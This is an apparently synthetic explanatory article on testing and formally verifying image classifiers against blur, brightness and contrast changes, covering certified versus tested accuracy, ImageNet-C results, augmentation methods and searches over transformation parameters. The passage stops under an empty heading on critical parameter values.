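# Robustness of image classifiers to blur and brightness changes: what is verified and what is tested

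## What robustness to blur and brightness means and how it is counted

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many simple arithmetic steps using numbers fitted to labelled examples during training. A classifier can be accurate on clean photographs and still change its answer when the same scene is slightly darker or blurrier. Robustness means that the answer stays the same under a stated amount of change. Researchers test it by running the classifier on altered pictures, and verify it by proving mathematically that no alteration of a given kind can change the answer. Both approaches yield percentages, which are easy to misread without knowing what was changed, by how much, and which images were counted.

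### Images, scores and answers

A digital image is an array of numbers. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, one each for red, green and blue. A 224 × 224 pixel photograph, a common input size for classifiers trained on ImageNet (a large public collection of labelled photographs), therefore has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Image files usually store whole numbers from 0 to 255, and *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) follows this convention. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) rescales the values to run from 0 (black) to 1 (full intensity), as do the formulas below. A change of 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale is about 25 steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

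A brightness change has infinitely many possible results on a continuous scale, but only finitely many when pixel values are whole numbers. VeriVis, the tool that Pei and colleagues built, uses whole numbers and can therefore try every possible result.

The classifier itself is a function. In the notation of Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, the network turns the array $x$ into one score per category, and the answer is the category with the highest score:

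$$h(x) = \arg\max_j f_j(x)$$

Only the order of the scores matters. When a photograph is darkened, the highest score may fall a lot and still be the highest, but if two scores are close, a barely visible change can swap them.

### Brightness and contrast

A brightness shift adds the same number $b$ to every value:

$$x'_i = x_i + b$$

A patch of sky at 0.9 with $b = 0.4$ becomes 1.3, which an ordinary image file cannot store. Image software therefore usually clips the result to the valid range:

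$$x'_i = \min(1, \max(0, x_i + b))$$

Clipping destroys information. Adding 0.4 to values of 0.7 and 0.9 gives 1.1 and 1.3, which are still 0.2 apart. Clipping sets both to 1, so the detail that separated cloud from sky is lost, as in an overexposed photograph. Clipping also breaks the rule that shifting by $b_1$ and then by $b_2$ is the same as shifting by $b_1 + b_2$. Li and colleagues base their guarantees on properties of this sort, and their formula has no clipping step. A guarantee about $x + b$ covers the clipped picture only if no value leaves the range or the classifier itself clips as its first step. Two results for "brightness up to 40%" may therefore concern different sets of pictures.

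A contrast change multiplies every pixel value by a positive factor, which stretches or shrinks the differences between light and dark. Pei and colleagues call this factor the gain. Li and colleagues combine contrast and brightness changes, writing the result as $e^k(x + b)$ in their theory and as $(1 + c)x + b$ in their experiments. Both formulas produce the same family of images, but their parameters differ. A contrast change $c$ between −40% and +40% corresponds to $k$ between about −0.51 and 0.34, and $b$ in the second formula equals $e^k$ times $b$ in the first. Values that look moderate separately can combine into a severe change. With $c$ and $b$ both at 0.4, a mid-grey of 0.5 becomes 1.1, which is brighter than white.

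These formulas only roughly model a camera. A longer exposure multiplies the light that reaches the sensor, so it is closer to the gain than to the constant shift. The constant shift is closer to stray light spreading over the whole frame. Both formulas apply the same change to every pixel, so a shadow across half the road, or glare from a low sun in one corner, needs its own formula.

### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel by a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The operation is a convolution, and the small table of weights is the kernel. Brückner and Lomuscio write it as

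$$(x * K)[i,j] = \sum_{k,l} x[i+k,\, j+l]\; K[k,l]$$

and apply it to each colour separately. The weights normally sum to 1, which keeps the overall brightness of the picture unchanged.

Box blur is the simplest case. An $s$ by $s$ kernel gives every pixel in the square the same weight, $1/s^2$, so a 3 by 3 box has nine weights of 1/9. Gaussian blur gives nearby pixels more weight than distant ones. In the form used by *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), the weight at horizontal distance $u$ and vertical distance $v$ is

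$$G_\sigma(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ sets the width of the blur in pixels. That paper treats $\sigma$ of 0.5, 1 and 2 as mild, moderate and strong. Li and colleagues state the strength as the square, $\alpha = \sigma^2$, so their limit of 36 means a $\sigma$ of 6 and not of 36. They apply that limit both to ImageNet photographs and to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits 28 pixels wide. A $\sigma$ of 6 is more than a fifth of the width of a digit and less than 3% of the width of a 224-pixel photograph, so an identical number stands for very different damage.

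Motion blur averages along a line. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (2026) gives it as a uniform weight of $1/L$ along a segment of length $L$ and zero everywhere else. On a 3 by 3 grid at 45°, this becomes three weights of 1/3 on the diagonal from top right to bottom left. To vary the strength, Brückner and Lomuscio slide from a kernel $I$ that leaves the image alone to the full blur kernel $P$:

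$$K_z = (1 - z)\,I + z\,P, \qquad 0 \le z \le 1$$

For the diagonal kernel, the centre weight is then $1 - 2z/3$ and the other two are each $z/3$. Because convolution is linear, the picture at $z = 0.5$ is an even mixture of the sharp photograph and the fully blurred one. A camera that shook half as far would instead produce a streak half as long.

Blur kernels match real camera effects less closely than their names suggest. *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) links plain blur to an out-of-focus camera and motion blur to camera shake, panning or fast-moving subjects. *The Role of Noisy Data* uses Gaussian blur to represent either defocus or motion. *Toward Efficient Deep Blind RAW Image Restoration* (2024) notes that most work on restoring images relies on Gaussian kernels, though some researchers model defocus as a disk. In *Dynamic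 Gaussian Splatting from Defocused and Motion-blurred Monocular Videos* (2025), motion kernels estimated from real video trace the path of the camera, while defocus kernels look roughly Gaussian and vary with a pixel's distance from the plane of focus. A single Gaussian kernel for the whole frame therefore imitates defocus fairly well when everything in view is at about the same distance, but less well for a street with a near kerb and a far junction.

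### Robustness of a single image

All of these are transformations in the same sense: a rule $\phi(x, \alpha)$ that changes a whole image $x$ with a strength $\alpha$ of one or a few numbers. A claim of robustness also needs a parameter range $S$, the set of strengths it covers, for instance every brightness shift from −0.4 to 0.4. Li and colleagues then define the goal as

$$h(\phi(x, \alpha)) = h(x) \quad \text{for every } \alpha \in S$$

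A robustness claim is false if the classifier's answer changes at even one strength in the range. Failures can occur anywhere in the range, so success at −0.4 and at 0.4 does not settle what happens at 0.17. The property is also local, meaning it concerns one image. Pei and colleagues distinguish it from global safety, which would require the same of all possible inputs and is much harder to achieve. Published percentages summarize local results over a test set.

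### Why limits on pixel distance do not fit

Much of the research on robustness uses a different definition, which requires the classifier's answer to stay the same for every array within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. This definition suits deliberately crafted noise. *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2018) defines local robustness to photometric changes such as brightness and to geometric changes, and shows that earlier notions of robustness could not capture it.

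A calculation makes the trouble plain. Take a brightness shift of 0.1 on a 224 by 224 colour image, without clipping. Each of the 150,528 values moves by 0.1, so the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the sum of squares) is

$$0.1 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 38.8$$

The picture looks slightly brighter to a person. Yet when Li and colleagues also let each pixel change independently, on top of rotation and brightness changes, they limit this extra disturbance to a Euclidean length of 0.05, nearly 800 times shorter than the brightness change.

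Raising the limit to 38.8 does not help, because a ball of that radius contains far more than brighter versions of the picture. If the values in a hazy photograph have a standard deviation of 0.1, its distance from a flat grey image is also 38.8, so the ball includes an image in which the object has vanished. A brightness shift of 0.4 has a length of about 155, and a ball of that radius includes a flat grey image for any photograph with a standard deviation of up to 0.4. That covers almost any ordinary picture, since values between 0 and 1 cannot have a standard deviation above 0.5. No classifier could or should give the same answer throughout such a ball.

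The other common measure is the largest change to any single value. By that measure the brightness shift of 0.1 has size 0.1, so a proof covering all changes of up to 0.1 per value would cover it. But the proof would also have to cover changes that move each of the 150,528 values up or down independently, whereas the shift adds the same number to all of them. A classifier may withstand every uniform brightening of up to 0.1 and still fail on some intricate pattern of the same size. Blur requires a much larger limit. A 3 by 3 box blur reduces a lone white pixel on a black background from 1 to 1/9, a change of almost 0.9, and a limit that large allows nearly every possible image. Brückner and Lomuscio attribute the difficulty to the fact that a blurred pixel's value depends on the values around it, which a separate limit for each pixel cannot express. Duong, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying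 Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network*, make the same objection for filtering in general, in sound as well as in images.

Setting the limit on the strength of the transformation avoids both problems. It allows only images that the transformation can produce, and the range has one or two dimensions instead of 150,528. Someone must still judge whether a person would see the same object in every image in the range, because a strong enough blur can erase any object.

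### The same answer and the correct answer

The definition above requires only that the answer stay the same, whether or not it matches the true label. A classifier that calls a husky a wolf at every brightness from −0.4 to 0.4 is therefore robust on that image. A program that answers "cat" to everything is robust on all images, but correct only on images of cats.

Robustness can therefore be counted in two ways. The verified fraction is the share of test images for which a method shows that no setting in the range changes the classifier's answer. Certified accuracy is the share that are both verified and correctly classified, so it cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unmodified images classified correctly. Li and colleagues report certified accuracy on 500 images from each test set. Pei and colleagues used the weaker measure, the verified fraction, which was 28.5% of 100,000 ImageNet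 test images for median smoothing, a relative of blur. The network had a clean accuracy of 70.7%. Because it misclassified the other 29.3% of unmodified images, these figures are not enough to calculate how many of the verified images were also correctly classified.

Similar names can refer to different measures. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 84.24% for one small network, under a definition that does not require the label to be correct. The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports "robustness accuracy" as a share of correctly classified images only. For horizontal motion blur, one of the paper's verifiers proved robustness in 169 of 300 cases, or 56.3%. Multiplying such a figure by the clean accuracy makes it comparable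 with certified accuracy, assuming that the chosen images are typical. With a clean accuracy of 80%, for example, 56.3% would become about 45%.

Of the other 131 of those 300 cases, the verifier found a counterexample, an allowed picture that the network gets wrong, in 73 and ran out of time on 58. These outcomes are standard in the field. The annual competition for verification programs awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, deducts 150 for a wrong result, and gives none for a timeout or an "unknown" (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). An image with neither a proof nor a counterexample is undecided, so it may or may not be robust.

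A counterexample that only narrowly breaks the property can be doubtful, because computers round their arithmetic and two programs may compute slightly different scores for the same picture. The 2026 organisers therefore reran each submitted counterexample in a fixed software environment. If it broke the property only when the outputs were allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, they gave it full points but did not let it overturn another program's proof.

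### The ordering of certified, true and tested accuracy

The third percentage, tested robust accuracy, is the share of images that the classifier still gets right under every setting that a test or attack tried. An attack is a search for a setting that causes an error. The attack success rate is the share of images the classifier initially got right for which the attack finds such a setting.

Between the proved figure and the tested one lies the quantity of real interest, the true robust accuracy: the share of images that the classifier gets right at every setting in the range, whether or not anyone has shown it. Let the range include "no change", and let $C$ be the set of images with a proof and a correct answer, $R$ the truly robust and correct images, and $T$ those that survived the tests. A valid proof covers every setting, so an image in $C$ is also in $R$. An image in $R$ is right at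 every setting, so it is right at whichever settings the attack tried, which puts it in $T$. Dividing by the number of test images gives

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{tested robust accuracy}$$

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) states the same ordering for limits on pixel distance and uses it as a check, since a successful attack on an image with a proof would mean an error in the proof or the program. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) stresses that the two figures differ in kind. The lower figure is a minimum that holds against any allowed attack, while the upper one counts the images that survive a fixed set of attacks and can fall under a better attack.

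The verified fraction does not belong in this chain because it includes images that the classifier gets wrong consistently, so it can exceed even the tested robust accuracy. The lower end of the chain is also less certain for smoothed classifiers, which answer by majority vote over many randomly transformed copies of the image. Nobody can compute that vote exactly, so *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derives a lower bound on certified accuracy that holds with high probability.

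The ordering holds only when the figures are for the same model, images and parameter range. Li and colleagues, for example, report a certified accuracy of 70.0% on ImageNet for their smoothed classifier under brightness shifts of up to 40% either way, and in the same table a tested robust accuracy of 18.4% for an ordinary network. A difference in range can also reverse the order, because a classifier's certified accuracy for shifts of up to 10% may be higher than its tested accuracy for shifts of up to 40%.

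### An example with 100 images

Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 90 of 100 unmodified test images. For a given range of brightness shifts, an attack finds an error on 30 of the 90. A verifier proves that the classifier stays correct throughout the range on 45 others. The remaining 15 are undecided.

| Measure | Images counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90 | 100 | 90% |
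| Certified accuracy | 45 | 100 | 45% |
| Tested robust accuracy | 90 − 30 = 60 | 100 | 60% |
| True robust accuracy | 45 to 60 | 100 | 45% to 60% |
| Attack success rate | 30 | 90 | 33% |
| Proved share of the correct images | 45 | 90 | 50% |

The 15-point gap between certified and tested accuracy consists entirely of undecided images. If more computing time produced proofs for ten of them and counterexamples for the other five, all three accuracies would be 55%, even though the classifier had not changed. The verified fraction in the example could be anything from 45% to 55%, because the example does not specify how many of the ten misclassified images provably keep their wrong answer across the range.

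The attack success rate needs the most care in comparisons, because it leaves out images that the classifier got wrong before the attack. Under attack, this classifier misclassifies 40 of the 100 images, 30 because of the attack and 10 that it already got wrong. A worse classifier that gets 60 images right and loses 20 of them to the attack has the same attack success rate of 33%, but its tested robust accuracy is 40%.

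## Testing with blurred and brightened images

A tester can show every classifier the same altered photographs, or can look, for each classifier and each photograph, for the alteration that does the most harm. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew this distinction when they introduced what became the standard corruption benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images degraded in standard ways at standard strengths. For a transformation $\phi$ and a correct label $y$, a benchmark estimates an average over strengths that someone chose in advance:

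$$A_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[P(h(\phi(x,\alpha)) = y)\big]$$

A search aims at the worst case over the whole parameter range $S$:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = P\big(h(\phi(x,\alpha)) = y \ \text{ for every } \alpha \in S\big)$$

The second quantity is the true robust accuracy, which the tested robust accuracy can only equal or exceed.

### ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by degrading each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs in 15 ways at five severities, which produced 3.75 million images. The 15 corruptions fall into four categories: noise, blur, weather and digital. The blur category contains defocus, frosted glass, motion (from a fast-moving camera) and zoom (from a camera moving quickly towards its subject). Brightness comes under weather, because daylight varies, and contrast comes under digital. Gaussian blur belongs to a separate set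 of four corruptions, which researchers can use to tune their methods without using the test corruptions. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide in ten categories.

The benchmark stores its images as lightly compressed JPEG files, so a motion-blurred photograph also has slight compression damage. Some corruptions vary randomly within a single severity level to imitate the variation in real scenes.

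The severity levels range from barely visible changes to ones so strong that a person might not recognize the object. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal image representations, leaves out the highest level, severity 5, because it changes the images too drastically. Some errors at that level may therefore be due more to the damaged image than to the classifier.

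### Corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide each classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let $E_{s,c}^f$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^f}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

and the mean corruption error, or mCE, averages this over the 15 corruptions. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. If AlexNet gets 80% of defocused pictures wrong on average and a newer network gets 60% wrong, the newer network has a corruption error of 75%. The figure is a ratio and not a failure rate, and it can exceed 100%.

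A network can lower its corruption error simply by being more accurate on everything. The relative corruption error therefore compares how much each network loses from its own clean error:

$$\text{Relative } CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^f - E_{\text{clean}}^f\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

Suppose the newer network in the example gets 20% of clean images wrong, and defocus raises its error rate by 40 percentage points. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong, and defocus raises its error rate by 36.5 points. The newer network's relative corruption error is then about 110% (40/36.5), so it loses more accuracy to defocus than AlexNet does, although it makes fewer errors in total.

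In the original results, ResNet-50, then a common choice of network, had a clean error of 23.9% and an mCE of 76.7%, but its relative mCE was 105.0%. Its corruption error was 57% for brightness, 71% for contrast, 75% for defocus blur, 78% for motion blur, 80% for zoom blur and 89% for frosted glass blur. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the years of progress from AlexNet to ResNet had barely changed robustness itself. Some larger networks did better. ResNeXt-101, for example, had an mCE of 62.2% and a relative mCE of 80.1%.

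### Results for recent models

These figures are now out of date. *DINOv3* (2025) reports an mCE of 19.6% for the image encoder of the same name, with a linear classifier trained on top. An encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that other programs can use. In the same comparison, the mCE was 22.7% for PE-core, 24.1% for DINOv2 and 30.0% for SigLIP 2.

Clean accuracy no longer explains the differences in corruption error between models. SigLIP 2 classifies 89.1% of clean images correctly and DINOv3 88.4%, yet SigLIP 2's corruption error is about 50% higher. Relative to AlexNet, DINOv3 has also improved more on corrupted images than on clean ones. Its clean error of 11.6% is about 27% of AlexNet's, while its errors on corrupted images average about 20% of AlexNet's. ResNet-50 improved more on clean images, where its error was 55% of AlexNet's, than on corrupted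 ones, where it averaged 77%.

An mCE combines the four blurs, brightness and contrast with nine other corruptions, and fewer papers report results by type of corruption. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested classifiers built on DINOv2 and on CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. They averaged accuracy over five evenly spaced strengths of each transformation. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists CLIP's accuracy on each of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C. In *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), Akkaya, Jeeveswaran and colleagues report results at every severity for DeiT-S, a small network, on 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

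| Accuracy (%) | Clean | Brightness | Contrast | Defocus | Glass | Motion | Zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (Liu and colleagues) | 86.6 | 85.7 | 86.4 | 82.2 | 82.9 | – | – |
| CLIP (Liu and colleagues) | 68.4 | 66.3 | 67.3 | 60.1 | 59.0 | – | – |
| CLIP on ImageNet-C (*Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation*) | – | 55.0 | 17.6 | 24.1 | 15.8 | 25.0 | 26.6 |
| DeiT-S, severity 3 (Akkaya and colleagues) | 80.9 | 75.2 | 62.7 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 53.2 | 53.7 |
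| DeiT-S, severity 5 (Akkaya and colleagues) | 80.9 | 65.5 | 19.5 | 25.9 | 32.2 | 37.3 | 45.6 |

In every row, brightening reduces performance less than any of the blurs, perhaps partly because of the choice of settings. Liu and colleagues follow Hendrycks and Dietterich in adding a positive amount, here 0.1 to 0.5, to each pixel's "value" (a measure of its lightness), so none of the settings darkens the image.

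Accuracy under reduced contrast depends heavily on how much the contrast is reduced. Liu and colleagues shrink each pixel's distance from the mean to between 30% and 70% of its original value, and CLIP loses 1.1 points. On ImageNet-C, CLIP's accuracy under reduced contrast is 17.6%. The two evaluations may use different versions of CLIP, but most of a gap that wide probably comes from how strongly each reduces contrast. Within a single test, DeiT-S also falls from 72.3% at severity 1 to 19.5% at severity 5.

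A classifier with a better average over all corruptions can also do worse on particular ones. Akkaya and colleagues propose FDT, a network that concentrates its computation on selected parts of the picture. At severity 5, FDT scores higher than DeiT-S on the average of all corruptions (39.0% against 37.4%), but lower on defocus (20.9% against 25.9%), zoom (42.9% against 45.6%), motion (36.3% against 37.3%) and contrast (14.6% against 19.5%). Someone who relied on the average to choose between them for a camera that often loses focus would therefore pick the wrong one.

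Blur remains a problem for newer and more general systems. *GRAPE-Bench* (2026) tests models that answer questions about videos, a different task from classification. Across 23 open models, defocus lowered average accuracy from 81.6% to 67.5%, motion blur lowered it from 80.6% to 73.5%, and overexposure lowered it by 5.7 points. For 22 of the 23 models, defocus was the second most damaging of 12 corruptions, after an obstruction on the glass in front of the camera.

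### Training on altered images

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its training images as well as the originals. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions, because the score would then overstate how well the network handles changes it has not seen in training. Most methods use other alterations, and researchers hope the benefit carries over to the benchmark's corruptions. AugMix combines several chains of simple image operations into one training image. TrivialAugment applies a single operation chosen at random, and Mixup blends pairs of training examples.

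*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods on ImageNet-C and on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$, which has a different set of corruptions. The last row of the table is for a modern training recipe that combines stronger augmentation with better optimization, so augmentation accounts for only part of its result.

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | mCE on ImageNet-C (%) | mCE on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$ (%) |
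|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 75.7 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| AugMix | 76.2 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 76.7 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Mixup | 76.7 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50 with modern recipe | 80.7 | 66.5 | 66.1 |

All four lower the corruption error without lowering clean accuracy, but their ranking depends on which corruptions are tested. TrivialAugment is the best of the three single methods on ImageNet-C and the worst of them on ImageNet-$\bar{C}$. The size of the network matters too. For MobileNetV2, a small network meant for phones, the modern recipe lowered the mCE on ImageNet-C only from 86.2% to 86.1%.

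AugMix improves accuracy moderately. At severity 5, Li and colleagues measured 65.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for a network trained with AugMix and 53.9% for an ordinary network. On ImageNet-C the figures were 25.7% and 18.3%, so the AugMix network still misclassified about three quarters of the most heavily degraded images.

Filtering the pictures can also reduce corruption error. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran each picture through a filter that evens out local contrast, then trained a ResNet-50 for five more rounds on the filtered pictures. Its mCE fell from 76.7% to 74.5%. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) suggests that pretraining on very large image collections has a larger effect, which would fit DINOv3's low corruption error.

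None of these results shows whether training on one kind of blur helps with another, and the direct evidence is discouraging. Hendrycks and Dietterich report that Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich found in 2016 that fine-tuning networks on one type of blur did not prepare them well enough for other types, and that fine-tuning on several at once could slightly lower performance. They also cite Geirhos and colleagues, who found in 2017 that fine-tuning on specific corruptions did not generalize.

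Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, fed a trained network clean and motion-blurred versions of the same pictures and recorded how the values in one of its layers changed. They then added random noise with the same pattern of variation to that layer and retrained the later layers on clean pictures only. At blur severity 4, accuracy on motion-blurred pictures rose from 30% to 64%. With noise that lacked this pattern, accuracy was 29%, no better than with no noise.

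The noise helped with the change it was derived from, but for most natural changes, noise derived from a different change gave little or no gain over adding no noise. The main experiments use a small network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28-pixel greyscale pictures of clothing. They are therefore weak evidence about large pretrained models, but their results agree with the older studies on photographs. A network trained against Gaussian blur needs to be tested separately on motion blur before anyone relies on it for a shaking camera.

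### Searching for the worst setting

Blur and brightness have few parameters, which makes searching them far easier than searching over every pixel. Random sampling is the simplest method. The tester draws $n$ strengths from the parameter range, runs the classifier on each altered picture, and counts the image as failed if any answer is wrong. If the failing settings make up a share $p$ of the range, the chance of hitting at least one is

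$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a classifier fails on 5% of the range of settings, 21 random draws have about a 66% chance of including at least one failing setting, and 59 draws are needed for a 95% chance. If it fails on only 1% of the range, 299 draws are needed for the same chance.

Grid search replaces the random draws with $m$ evenly spaced values from $a$ to $b$, the two ends of the range, at a spacing of $(b-a)/(m-1)$. Every failing interval at least as long as the spacing contains a grid point. A grid of 21 points therefore always finds a failing interval that covers 5% of the range, while 21 random draws would miss it about a third of the time. The grid can miss a shorter interval that falls between two points. The number of test images grows quickly with the number of parameters. Using 21 values each for brightness and contrast produces 441 versions of each original image, and a third parameter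 with 21 values brings the total to 9,261.

Liu and colleagues compared evenly spaced and random sampling by measuring how widely a model's embeddings spread as the strength of JPEG compression varied. They defined the spread as the radius of the smallest ball containing all the embeddings. The measured radius came close to its final value with 5 evenly spaced settings or 20 random ones. That result does not justify using a five-point grid to find errors, because an embedding can move smoothly while the model's answer changes and then changes back between two grid points.

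Gradient search uses the network's internal arithmetic to decide where to look next. It needs a loss $L$, a number that grows as the classifier moves away from the correct answer, and proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a starting strength $\alpha_0$ in the range and make the altered picture.
2. Compute the loss and its derivative with respect to the strength.
3. Move the strength a small step $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pull it back to the nearest allowed value if it has left the range.
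4. Stop if the answer is wrong. Otherwise repeat, and after a set number of steps start again from another point.

With the signed version of the step, the update is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \text{proj}_S\left(\alpha_t + \eta \,\text{sign}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha}\right)$$

where $\text{proj}_S$ stands for the pulling back. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, a standard attack on individual pixels, applied here to the transformation parameter.

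The derivative comes from the chain rule. A brightness shift $b$ changes every pixel of the altered picture $x'$ by the same amount, so

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'_i}$$

For the contrast parameter $c$ in $(1+c)x+b$, each term is weighted by $x_i$. For a blur that goes gradually from the sharp image to its fully blurred version $x * P$, each term is weighted by $(x*P)_i - x_i$, the change full blurring would make to that pixel.

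A brightness attack is weaker than an attack on separate pixels because it shifts all pixels in the same direction. Some pixels raise the loss when they become brighter and others when they become darker, so many of their effects cancel when summed. An attack on separate pixels can move each one in the direction that raises the loss. Clipping weakens the brightness attack further, since brightening the image doesn't change pixels that are already white.

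Gradient search can also stop at a strength where every small change lowers the loss, even though another strength in the range gives a higher loss. With a single parameter, a fine grid avoids this problem and takes little compute. Gradients become more useful as the number of parameters grows. For combined contrast and brightness changes on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that an undefended network had 21.0% accuracy under random sampling and 9.6% under attacks that adapt to the classifier. They report the stronger of two adaptive attacks, one of them PGD, so gradients alone may not explain the further drop.

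If any of these methods finds a misclassified image, the result is conclusive, because the image was made with a known setting and anyone can run the classifier on it to see the wrong answer. Finding no such image shows only that the tried settings are harmless for the original image. Testing more settings reduces the doubt, but no finite number of trials can rule out errors across a continuous range without a further argument about what the network does between the tested settings. Pei and colleagues' exhaustive check avoids this problem for whole-number pixel values.

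### Success rates of brightness, contrast and blur attacks

Li and colleagues report that random brightness changes of up to 40% in either direction cut the accuracy of an ordinary ImageNet classifier from 74.4% to 21.8%. If the images that fail were all classified correctly at first, the attack success rate is $(74.4 - 21.8)/74.4$, or about 71%. The changes required no knowledge of the network's internals. Because the range includes darkening and the pixel values are not clipped, the test allows images that ImageNet-C does not contain.

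Two better-known figures are unreliable. In introducing their work, Li and colleagues write that brightness and contrast attacks reach a success rate of 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and of 71% to 100% on ImageNet. For the ImageNet range they cite Hendrycks and Dietterich, who ran a fixed benchmark without searching for the worst setting and reported no attack success rate. The range almost certainly comes from their column of corruption errors for contrast, which runs from 71 for ResNet-50 to 100 for AlexNet. Each value in that column is a model's error as a percentage of AlexNet's, so AlexNet's own value is 100 by definition. The 71% computed above from Li and colleagues' own experiment matches the low end of the range by coincidence.

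The source cited for the CIFAR-10 figure is *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, a 2018 paper by Hosseini and Poovendran. Its colour attack randomly shifts a picture's hue and saturation but leaves the "value" channel, which carries lightness, unchanged. Neither number is therefore evidence about brightness or contrast, and the measured drop from 74.4% to 21.8% is the better figure to quote.

Duong, Nguyen and colleagues found horizontal motion blur settings that cause a failure in 24% of their cases, and the share could be as high as 44% if all the undecided cases also contain one. Those figures apply to the networks and blur strengths in that study, and a stronger blur would presumably produce more failures.

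### How a good average can coexist with a high attack success rate

A benchmark averages results over all altered images, whereas an attack succeeds on a photograph if the classifier gets at least one altered version of it wrong. Suppose a classifier is tested on 100 photographs at five brightness settings each, and gets every photograph wrong at exactly one setting, which is not the same for all photographs. Its average accuracy is 80%, but an attacker who can choose among the five settings succeeds on all 100 photographs.

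The same counting gives limits for any published average. Let $e$ be the average error over $m$ settings. Among $N$ photographs there are then $Nme$ failures, and each photograph that fails at all accounts for at least one of them and at most $m$. The share of photographs with at least one failure therefore satisfies

$$e \;\le\; \text{share with a failure} \;\le\; \min(1,\, m e)$$

Under the brightness changes of Liu and colleagues, DINOv2's average accuracy over five settings was 85.7%, less than a point below its clean accuracy. The average error is therefore 14.3%, which means that between 14.3% and 71.5% of photographs fail at one setting or more. Tested robust accuracy, the share of photographs classified correctly at all five settings, could be anything from 28.5% to 85.7%. The true value is probably near the top of that range, because a photograph that a classifier gets wrong at one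 brightness is likely to be wrong at others too, and 13.4% are wrong with no change at all. The average alone cannot establish this, but publishing the tested robust accuracy would, and it would need no further runs of the classifier.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second benchmark, ImageNet-P, that comes closer to measuring this kind of instability. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames in which a photograph changes gradually, for instance through brightening or motion blur. The score is the share of steps at which the classifier's answer changes, whether or not either answer is correct. ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, changed its answer at 15.6% of steps as the picture was gradually rescaled. Over 30 steps, that averages four to five changes per sequence, although neighbouring frames look nearly identical.

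A classifier can improve on average without improving in the worst case. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a defence against pixel attacks that other researchers had already broken. Its predictions still changed about 41% less often under the ordinary image changes in a small-image version of ImageNet-P. *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports a similar result for DINOv2, which withstood blur, compression and conversion to grey but collapsed under a basic PGD attack on pixels. That attack could change each pixel separately, so the collapse does not show that any blur setting makes DINOv2 fail. Finding such settings would require a search over the blur parameter itself.

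## Checking every possible setting of a transformation

VeriVis can check a whole range of brightness shifts because ordinary image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so many settings round to exactly the same picture. If there are few enough distinct pictures, a tester can run the classifier on all of them. If every answer matches the one for the original picture, no brightness shift in the range changes the classifier's answer for that picture. Pei and colleagues released the tool in 2017 and presented it at a workshop on testing deep learning in 2019.

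### Critical parameter values

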